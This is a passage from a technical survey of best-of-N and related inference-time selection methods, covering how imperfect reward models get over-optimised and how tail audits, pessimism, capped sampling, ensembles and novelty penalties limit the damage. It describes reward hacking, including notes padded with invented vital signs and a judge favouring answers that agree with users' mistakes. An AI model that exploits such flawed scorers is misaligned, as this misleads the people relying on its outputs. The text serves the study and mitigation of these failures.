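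VGB can only delete from the end, so correcting an early mistake means discarding everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for models that fill in blanks in any order. Its walk can erase any token, and is more likely to erase one whose removal raises the estimated value. When each move changes one token, the number of moves still grows only as $H^2$ if the estimated values are within a constant factor of the true values. The moves need careful weighting because the most direct extension of VGB is exponentially slow. In repairing faulty bracket strings, the new walk reached near-perfect accuracy with substantially fewer moves than VGB.

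### Many partial outputs at once

A walk is sequential, so extra processors can't shorten it much. *Sequential Monte Carlo* instead develops $N$ partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it extends every particle by one step and gives it the weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})/\hat V(y_{1:h-1})$. It then draws $N$ particles from these, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, so prefixes with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped.

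Along any one output, the weights multiply to the final weight $g(y)$ divided by a constant, so the intermediate errors cancel. The danger is that a good prefix with a low score may disappear before its later scores can rescue it. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the resulting error. If the intended distribution makes no single step more than $C_{\text{act}}$ times as probable as the base model does, no event's probability is off by more than

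$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{act}}}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2_h}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_h$ measures how far the verifier's distribution over prefixes of length $h$ is from the intended one. The number of particles must therefore grow like $H^2$, but the parallel running time grows only like $H$. With exact values, $C_{\text{act}} = 2$ and $H = 100$, the bound requires two million particles for an error of 0.1. Some growth is unavoidable. If the values may be off by a constant factor, every method that prunes without looking ahead needs a number of particles that grows almost as fast as $\log H$.

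With 32 particles, the method was at least as accurate as best-of-32 with the same verifier on most MATH500 problems. On ten of these problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the verifier separated good prefixes from bad ones, and found that a larger divergence from the intended distribution often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also lose some kinds of correct ones. That loss may not matter when a problem needs only one right answer.

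Selecting more sharply for high values can lower the final reward, even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example where this happens with *beam search*, which keeps only the top-scoring prefixes at each step. Outputs are strings of 20 bits. Strings that start with 1 all have a true reward of about 0.002. Strings that start with 0 have a reward of 1 if their last ten bits are all 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Halfway through, prefixes that start with 1 have twice the value of the others, so beam search with up to 512 prefixes discards every prefix that could lead to a reward of 1 and ends with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling in proportion to the base probability times the reward gives an average reward of at least one third.

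## Can the danger be detected before deployment?

Before deployment, developers can label some outputs and compare the labels with the verifier's scores. They usually summarize the comparison as pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the verifier gives the better output the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is a poor measure of how well the verifier judges the top-scoring outputs that best-of-N returns, because only about 20 of 1000 random pairs contain an output from the top 1% of scores.

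### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues propose measuring the top of the ranking directly. Their *tail excess* is the average true reward in the top share $t$ of scores, minus the overall average:

$$E_t = \frac1t\int_{1-t}^{1} Q(u)\,du \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*],$$

where $Q(u)$ is again the average true reward at score quantile $u$. Tail excess is therefore the gain over a single draw from threshold rejection sampling that accepts the top share $t$.

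The tail excess can change sign with the choice of $t$. In the four-output example, it is $-0.40$ for the top 1% but $+0.46$ for the top eighth. Best-of-N mostly returns outputs from around the top $1/N$, so the figure for the top eighth is informative about $N = 8$ but much less so about $N = 64$. A positive tail excess also doesn't rule out a decline in true reward as $N$ grows. In the same example, the true reward peaks at $N = 17$ and has dropped by 0.06 at $N = 32$, but the tail excess for the top eighth is positive because those outputs are still far better than average.

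To turn the statistic into a cap on $N$, Gui and colleagues split the labeled prompts into two halves. If the tail excess is negative on the first half, they cap $N$ at the value with the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they leave $N$ at its maximum. They measure the cap's effect on the second half, because a cap tested on the data used to choose it would look better than it is.

### Evidence from public candidate pools

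The data came from the pools of 32 answers in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) released with *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Each pool comes from one of four language models and belongs to one of five tasks. Gui and colleagues audited 13 reward models on each task, which makes 65 combinations. The tail excess of the top four answers was negative in six of them, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks:

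| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess | Best $N$ | Accuracy lost by $N = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

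For four of the six reward models, returning a random program beat best-of-N at every larger $N$. The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse and to document the main function, but less likely to include examples or assertions. These are only correlations, so they don't show what the reward models were responding to.

The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of $+0.130$ on programs by Llama-3-8B and $-0.127$ on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between generators. An audit of a reward model with one generator is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave with another.

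Swapping the two halves gave 130 tests, and in nine of them the chosen cap clearly helped on the other half. Tail excess predicted these nine with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for pairwise accuracy. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data show no clear advantage for tail excess. This may be because all six reward models in the table ranked programs about as well as a coin flip, or worse, so any ordinary accuracy test on code would have rejected them. Tail excess is meant for verifiers with high accuracy and a bad tail, which Gui and colleagues produced in simulation, but PPE contains none. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, did worse than guessing, with an area of 0.355.

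Where the tail excess was negative, capping $N$ raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. A soft selection rule tuned on the same data raised it by as much. Over all 65 combinations, capping raised accuracy by 0.85 points, because most needed no cap.

Two features of PPE limit what we can conclude from it about current systems. Its generators and reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so the concentration in code may not hold for newer ones. Frick and colleagues also dropped most prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. False acceptances do the most damage on the hardest prompts, so the remaining prompts may make best-of-N look safer than it is.

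### When the reward model sees only the answer

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues changed what the reward model could see. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the same answers in four formats:

| Input to the reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best $N$ | Accuracy lost by $N = 256$ (95% interval) |
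|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder instead of the question | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Question from another problem | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

With the question removed, the peak moved from $N = 64$ to $N = 4$, and the decline was statistically clear only in this format. Much of the failure may have come from the unfamiliar format, which presented the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The missing question alone does not seem to explain the failure, because accuracy held up when a placeholder hid the question just as completely.

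The grader may also have contributed, because it looked for a final answer in a box. The top-scoring answers in the answer-only format were less likely to contain one, so some may have been marked wrong because of their layout. But results kept improving up to $N = 256$ with a Skywork reward model given only the answers, and on the easier GSM8K problems no reward model showed a clear decline in either of the two formats tested there.

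### How far the labels reach

By the invisible-tail lemma, a pool of $K$ outputs per prompt cannot certify that sampling is safe at any $N$ above $K$. Extrapolating the curve doesn't help, for the same reason that early accuracy gains are weak evidence of where accuracy will level off.

Labels are also scarce for the high-scoring outputs that best-of-N tends to select. Suppose a developer has 1000 labeled outputs from the base model, each for a different prompt. Weighting each label by $Nu^{N-1}$ gives an estimate of best-of-N's true reward, but at $N = 64$ most of the weights are almost zero. The effective sample size is about $1000\,(2N-1)/N^2$, which is 31 labels at $N = 64$ and 8 at $N = 256$.

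Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, get more out of such data. They draw extra outputs for each prompt, which need scores but no labels, and use them to estimate the rank $u_i$ of each labeled output. They also fit a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the true reward. The estimate for $N$ is the average over prompts of

$$\hat m_i + N u_i^{N-1}\,\big(r^*_i - \hat\mu_i\big),$$

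where $\hat m_i$ is the average predicted reward of the best-of-N winner among the sampled outputs, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the prediction for the labeled output. If the predictions are good, the second term is small and adds little noise. If they are bad, it corrects them on average. (The full estimator replaces $Nu_i^{N-1}$ with an unbiased estimate from the finite pool.)

One way to choose $N$ is to compute, for each candidate value, a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, with the bounds holding for all candidates at once. The chosen $N$ is the one with the highest bound, or $N = 1$ if no bound is positive. With enough data, this rule is unlikely to choose an $N$ that does worse than the base model. The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so outputs may still get worse for some kinds of prompt.

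A developer who can collect fresh labels can more simply run best-of-64 and label the outputs it returns. A thousand labels give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. This requires generating 64,000 outputs, but generating and scoring an output usually costs far less than having an expert label it.

### What benchmarks predict about selected outputs

Most developers start from a published reward model and its benchmark score. The original RewardBench tested reward models on pairs of responses. In 2024, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine leading reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with those votes. Accuracy on PPE's human preference pairs was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the votes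 better than its average score did, which fits the idea that optimisation exploits weak spots. The peak and endpoint of the best-of-N curve were worse predictors, but the study tested training on fixed preference data, not selection at run time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained model, and concluded that accuracy may not fully reflect over-optimisation.

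The best evidence on selection itself comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Most of this benchmark requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven other tests.

The benchmark is more useful for discarding bad reward models than for choosing among good ones. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. Among the models reported individually, one that scored about 69 on the benchmark reached 52.4 with best-of-16, while one that scored 60 reached 53.6. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a fairly weak generator, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

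The correlation is between levels of performance at one value of $N$, so it doesn't show whether any model's performance starts to fall at a larger $N$. Benchmarks still aren't much better at testing for that decline. In *RMGAP* (2026), for example, "best-of-N accuracy" means choosing among only four candidates.

A reward model that is good at selecting outputs isn't necessarily good for reinforcement learning. Of the 17 reward models used for training, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at best-of-16 sampling, but it raised the trained model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised it to 60.2. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the top scorer having been built on a different model from the one being trained.

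### Where to collect new labels

Labels can also repair the verifier, and for that purpose it matters which outputs receive them. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who labels outputs drawn from some distribution $\rho$, corrects the score, and then trains the base model against the corrected score. They treat training as exact exponential tilting and measure regret in average true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Their bound is

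$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\;\times\;\max_{s,\,y}\frac{p_s(y)}{\rho(y)}\;\times\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}[\delta],$$

where $\delta$ is the error that remains after the correction and $p_s$ runs from the intended distribution at $s = 0$ to the realised one at $s = 1$.

The bound follows from the tilting integral in an earlier section. The regret equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p^*)$, which is $\frac1\beta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_s}[\delta]\,ds$. The variance of $\delta$ under $p_s$ is at most the largest ratio $p_s/\rho$ times its variance under $\rho$, and $\int_0^1 s\,ds = \frac12$.

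The middle ratio is a coverage factor, which is large if training could favor outputs that $\rho$ rarely produces. For the uncorrected score in the four-output example at $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is 28 when the labels come from the base model and 1.4 when they come from the tilted distribution. A hundred labels from the base model include one misjudged output on average, compared with 28 from the tilted distribution.

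The developer can't compute the path $p_s$, because it depends on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider every reward function close to the current score. For each output, they take the highest probability that tilting towards any of these functions would give it, then rescale these values to sum to one. The result is the *envelope distribution*, and it has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any choice of $\rho$. If the tilted model gives an output probability $z$, its value before rescaling is

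$$\frac{z}{z + (1-z)\,e^{-\sigma(z)/\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \min\!\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{z(1-z)}},\,S\right\},$$

where $M$ and $S$ limit the standard deviation and the range of the difference between the true reward and the score.

The developer first trains a model against the current score and draws outputs from it. A random acceptance step then favors outputs that are rare even for this model. After the accepted outputs are labeled, the developer uses the labels to correct the score and restarts training from the base model.

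In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second model scored them for completeness. Notes scored higher if they recorded vital signs, even invented ones. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the "true" labels for eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the scoring rubric. In the other experiment, a judge gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistaken beliefs, and labelling an answer replaced the judge's score for it with the true score. The unoptimised model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting towards the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%.

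| Source of the labels | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, out of 192 | Wrong answers after 256 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29 | 33.5% |
| Model trained on the uncorrected score | 1 | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 4 | 2.1% |

Most of the benefit came from no longer labeling the base model's outputs. For the clinical notes, labeling samples from the trained model without the acceptance step worked at least as well as the envelope, and the two methods chose 17 of the same 24 notes. This is unsurprising given the formula, because every long text has a tiny probability $z$, so the acceptance step treats nearly all texts alike unless $S/\beta$ is very large.

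The envelope has a clearer advantage when a score overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation with four such kinds, the trained model concentrated on the most overrated one, so labels on its outputs corrected that error but not the others. Its regret stayed above 3.4, while the envelope's was below 0.2 after 64 labels.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward is close to the current score, which a developer usually can't check. The clinical result also relies on a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of a physician, so any mistakes it shares with the scoring model would go unnoticed.

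## Which selection rules limit the damage?

A developer who can't get good labels for the selected outputs can still change how the system uses the scores. In best-of-N, drawing more candidates always strengthens the selection for high scores. A rule that sets this strength separately can use more candidates without increasing it.

### Pessimism about rare outputs

Huang and colleagues designed such a rule, *InferenceTimePessimism*, to reach the floor on regret that best-of-N can miss. It aims to return each output with probability

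$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;\mathrm{relu}\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\beta}\right), \qquad \mathrm{relu}(z)=\max\{z,0\}.$$

Outputs that score below the cut-off $c$ never come back. Above the cut-off, the weight grows in proportion to the score, where exponential tilting would make it grow exponentially. A smaller $\beta$ again means stronger selection. The cut-off is not a free choice, because the weights must average 1. The algorithm works as follows:

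1. Draw and score $N$ outputs, and find the cut-off at which their weights average 1. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
2. Compute the largest possible weight, $M = (R_{\max}-c)/\beta$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
3. Go through $N$ fresh outputs, accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by $M$, and return the first one accepted.
4. If all $N$ fail, return one more draw from the base model.

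The third step takes about $M$ draws on average.

In the four-output example with $\beta = 0.05$, the cut-off solves $0.10\,(1-c) + 0.01\,(1.5-c) = 0.05$, which gives $c = 0.591$. The rewards of mediocre and poor outputs fall below it. Good outputs become 8.2 times as probable and misjudged ones 18.2 times as probable. The idealised rule therefore returns good outputs 81.8% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.818, compared with a peak of 0.774 for best-of-N.

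#### Why the penalty protects

The target distribution maximises the average estimated reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C_p-1)$, where $C_p$ is the average factor by which a distribution $p$ raises the probability of the outputs it returns. Apart from constants, this penalty is the $\chi^2$ divergence from the base model. The change-of-measure step from an earlier section limits the average overrating of those outputs to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_p}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the verifier's mean squared error. For any positive $\beta$,

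$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_p} \;\le\; \frac{\beta C_p}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The penalty therefore covers the possible overrating, up to a constant, which is why the method is called pessimistic. Since the target distribution has the highest penalised score, it also beats any comparison policy $q$ on that measure. Converting the scores of both back into true rewards gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt C + \frac{\beta C}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

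where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of $q$. At $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$ the right side is $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which matches the floor up to a constant factor.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for the actual algorithm if $N$ is at least of order $R_{\max}\sqrt C/\varepsilon$, up to a logarithm. For $C = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R_{\max}=1$, this requires about 400 draws, ignoring constants and the logarithm, compared with 137 for best-of-N. They also show that a sampler can't guarantee this regret with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ draws.

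The guarantee is *scaling-monotonic*, meaning that for a fixed $\beta$ it holds at every larger $N$. This applies only to the bound, so the actual reward can still fall as $N$ grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. The guarantee also does not make every $\beta$ safe. At $\beta = 0.005$, the cut-off in the example rises to 1, so good outputs get a weight of zero and the rule returns only misjudged ones.

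The recommended $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer rarely knows. In the example, the recommended value is 0.047, reasonably close to the best value of 0.06. The best value gives a true reward of 0.833. Any $\beta$ between 0.034 and 0.077 gives a higher true reward than the best-of-N peak.

#### Experiments with pessimism

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, on MATH and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. Best-of-N used 8192 candidates, and pessimism used the same budget with the best $\beta$. When pessimism accepted nothing, the system fell back on best-of-N. With Mistral-7B as the generator, accuracy changed as follows relative to a single draw:

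| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a gain with the weakest reward model, OASST. With ArmoRM, it reduced the benefit, even though $\beta$ was tuned and $N$ wasn't. On one GSM8K problem examined closely, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-N would eventually always be right as $N$ grew, and caution about high scores can only hurt.

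A small test on open-ended instructions, with 128 prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to separate the two methods.

### Sampling uniformly from the top scores

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that draws $N$ outputs, keeps the $\lceil N/M\rceil$ with the highest scores, breaking ties at random, and returns one of these at random. With $N = M$, this is ordinary best-of-N. As $N$ grows with $M$ fixed, it approaches threshold rejection sampling with the threshold at the top $1/M$ of the base model's scores.

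The rule comes from maximising the average score minus a penalty of $R_{\max}$ times the excess mass, which is the total probability above a cap of $M$ times what the base model gives each output. Moving a unit of probability can raise the average score by at most $R_{\max}$, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The best policy therefore makes the top-scoring outputs exactly $M$ times as probable as the base model does until the probabilities sum to one, which happens after the top-scoring $1/M$ of the base model's probability.

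In the four-output example with $M = 10$, the top tenth of scores consists of all the misjudged outputs, which are 1% of draws, and good outputs worth another 9%. The true reward therefore approaches 0.90:

| $N$ | Best-of-$N$ | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.861 |
| 1000 | 0.000 | 0.896 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.900 |

With many samples, any whole number $M$ from 7 to 22 gives a higher true reward than best-of-N reaches at its peak. But at $M = 100$ the top share contains only misjudged outputs, and the true reward falls to zero.

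The guarantee concerns win rate, the probability of beating a fresh draw from the base model. The three-part proof for best-of-N carries over, except that no output now becomes more than about $M$ times as probable, whatever $N$ is. The regret is at most

$$\mathcal E_M + 2M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac1N,$$

where $\mathcal E_M$ is the excess mass of the comparison policy and $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the verifier's pairwise error. For $M = 10$ and a policy that returns only good outputs, the bound approaches 0.34 and the actual regret 0.08. If the win rate is measured against a different model, the last term shrinks only like $\sqrt{M/N}$.

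The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it is unaffected if the verifier gives misjudged outputs a 3 instead of a 1.5. The same change lowers the true reward of pessimism with $\beta = 0.05$ from 0.818 to 0.545. Sriraman and Block prove that, for win rate, the regret of pessimism with the best $\beta$ can be arbitrarily many times larger than the regret of their rule with the best $M$.

The cap also limits the gain from a good verifier. If perfectly accurate scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random choice from the top tenth averages 0.95 at most, while best-of-100 averages 0.99. Support for the rule is only theoretical so far, since Sriraman and Block report no experiments.

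### Is a well-tuned N good enough?

Sriraman and Block object that tuning $N$ may already solve the problem these rules address. They read the experiments by Huang and colleagues as showing that best-of-N with the best $N$ mostly outperformed pessimism, either in accuracy or by needing fewer samples. They expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method, even over their own rule, wherever a developer doesn't need performance to hold up as $N$ grows.

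Huang and colleagues report that the two methods perform similarly once $N$ is tuned. They attribute this to their benchmarks, where answers are either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger gap where quality takes many values, such as when a grader judges a whole proof and not just its final answer, but they leave testing this to future work.

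On tuning, they reply that a developer may have no way of knowing where over-optimisation begins, especially for each prompt separately. An audited cap on $N$ is a compromise across many prompts. Suppose half the prompts look like the four-output example, and in the other half misjudged outputs are a hundred times rarer, with poor outputs in their place. The best $N$ is 17 for the first kind and 59 for the second. Using 17 everywhere gives true rewards of 0.774 and 0.915 respectively, and using 59 gives 0.552 and 0.993. Choosing at random from the top tenth gives 0.900 and 0.999 with many samples, so one setting of $M$ does better than either choice of $N$ on both kinds of prompt.

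This works because good outputs make up a tenth of draws in both cases. On a harder prompt, where good outputs make up 1% of draws, mediocre ones 69% and misjudged ones 0.01%, the top tenth is mostly mediocre and the true reward is 0.55. On that prompt, $M = 100$ gives a true reward of 0.99, although it fails completely in the original example. A separate strength setting removes the danger of drawing too many samples, but the right strength still depends on the prompt.

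### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-N*, which approximates exponential tilting using a fixed number of candidates, also allows the number of samples and the strength of selection to be set separately. With a very large $\beta$ it returns a random candidate, and with a very small one it becomes ordinary best-of-N. For a fixed $N$, a well-chosen $\beta$ therefore can't do worse on average than either the base model or best-of-N.

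How much it helps depends on the scores. In the four-output example, with many candidates, its true reward peaks at 0.570, the same as for exact tilting. That is far better than best-of-256, at 0.076, but well below best-of-17, because tilting responds to the size of the scores.

Replacing each score by its rank among the base model's outputs removes most of this disadvantage. Weighting outputs exponentially by their score quantile $u$ gives a peak of 0.767, almost as high as best-of-N's. Khalaf and colleagues use this conversion in their tuning method, so a few very large scores affect their version of soft best-of-N less than one that uses raw scores.

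They also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which chooses the number of candidates at random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. The density of the returned quantile is

$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

For the same average quantile, this selection rule's KL divergence from the base model exceeds that of the exponential tilt by at most 0.007. By adjusting one parameter, a developer can therefore approximate the ideal result of KL-penalised training that uses ranks as the reward, without training a model.

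However, randomising $N$ gives no protection by itself. In the example, Best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.767 with an average of 17 draws and also approaches zero as $\mu$ grows, so $\mu$ needs as much tuning as $N$ does in best-of-N.

#### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues do that tuning with an algorithm called *HedgeTune*. It takes a sample of outputs with both estimated and true rewards, converts the estimated rewards to quantiles, and looks for the strength at which the average true reward stops changing. For best-of-N, the condition is that the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero:

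$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true reward at quantile $u$. The example has a solution at 16.5, which the algorithm rounds to 17. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that quantile and true reward have zero covariance among the returned outputs. At that point, selecting slightly more strongly no longer favors better outputs.

Tuning the strength requires true rewards, which are hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating it once against a language-model judge or a reward model too resource-intensive for everyday use, but errors in that judge or model then affect the tuned strength.

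The method also relies on their theorem that the curve changes direction at most once, which is false in general, as shown in an earlier section. So a point where the derivative is zero can be a minimum, or only one of several peaks. A developer who already has the labeled pool can avoid this problem by computing the whole best-of-N curve and choosing its highest point.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and made the score agree with the true reward except at the top, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates.

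They then trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels. On 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, over-optimisation appeared in some runs, where tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak true reward without the later decline. In runs where the score conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting ignored the score and sampled from the base model.

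### Adapting to the scores for each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* tries to choose the form of the weights separately for each prompt, without any true rewards. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it picks among the candidates using the weight

$$\left(1+(\alpha-1)\,\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is linear. For $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential form gives an output with the maximum score about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores zero. The ratio falls to 36 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 11 under the linear form.

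The rule sets $\alpha$ from the tail index described in an earlier section, which it estimates from roughly the top $\sqrt N$ scores. If the estimate is $\hat\kappa$, then

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant, in most experiments the median estimate across prompts. When many outputs score close to the maximum, $\hat\kappa$ is large and the weights become nearly linear. When high scores are rare, they become nearly exponential. The argument for this is that strong selection gains little in the crowded case, so avoiding distortion matters more, while in the other case a cautious rule would seldom pick out the few high-scoring outputs.

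The experiments in *Best-of-Tails* covered GSM8K, MATH and MMLU questions, with three generators, four reward models and up to 1024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of ordinary and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the linear rule stopped improving early. The paper reports that its own rule reached a higher peak accuracy than the linear rule and did not decline afterward. A test on open-ended instructions, which used a reward model's scores as the ground truth, gave similar results.

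The paper defines the linear rule in this comparison without the cut-off $c$ of InferenceTimePessimism, so low-scoring outputs keep part of their probability however small $\beta$ is. In the four-output example, the linear form of the weight above gives a true reward of at most 0.602, whereas pessimism with the cut-off reaches 0.833. The experiments may therefore understate how well pessimism can do.

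The tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be inaccurate when the scores form several clusters. The rule for turning $\hat\kappa$ into $\alpha$ is a heuristic, and $\beta$, $\kappa_0$ and the number of top scores still need validation. Given the same scores, $\alpha$ does not depend on how good the top outputs actually are.

### Combining several reward models

The rules so far take the score as given. Others try to correct it before selection. In an early example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores, for instance by taking the lowest. If the models make different mistakes, an output that one model scores too highly usually gets a lower score from another.

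Ensembles can't correct mistakes that all members share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with variance 0.5. Averaging five models lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.6, but adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members had similar error patterns.

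Even an incomplete correction can help. Suppose that only a tenth of the misjudged outputs in the four-output example get wrong scores from every member, and that taking the lowest score corrects the rest. Misjudged outputs then make up 0.1% of draws instead of 1%. The peak true reward of best-of-N rises from 0.774 to 0.954, with the new peak at 38 candidates, and the true reward drops below that of a single draw at around $N = 916$ instead of 92.

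Taking the lowest score also means that one member's unfairly low score is enough to get a good output rejected. The system must also run every member in full on every candidate, unless the members share part of their computation.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A measure of how unfamiliar an output is could show where to distrust the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, build one from the reward model itself. They freeze its first layers and train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the internal features that these layers compute. The predictor sees only ordinary responses from the base model, so it should predict the features of typical outputs well and those of unusual ones badly. Its squared prediction error becomes a penalty:

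$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \lambda\,\|P(y)-T(y)\|^2,$$

where $T(y)$ is the vector of actual features, $P(y)$ the predictor's output and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Best-of-N then uses the corrected score. The name *caution* marks the contrast with "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states where such a predictor fails.

The method needs prompts, responses from the base model and access to the reward model's internal features, but no quality labels. Scoring an output adds about as much compute as running the reward model itself.

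Yu and colleagues, who presented the work at ICLR 2026, generated responses with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, the weakest reward model in the pessimism experiments. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and tested up to 512 candidates:

| Score used for selection | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, $N=512$ | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, $N=512$ | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, $N=512$ |
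|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the corrected score beat the uncorrected score at its best $N$ by 3.3 points. Rules that only limit selection have mostly matched tuned best-of-N, so this result is some evidence that correcting the score can achieve more. Yu and colleagues argue that the kind of pessimism Huang and colleagues use is too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. However, the table compares caution only with its two components, and a 1.5-point decline remained.

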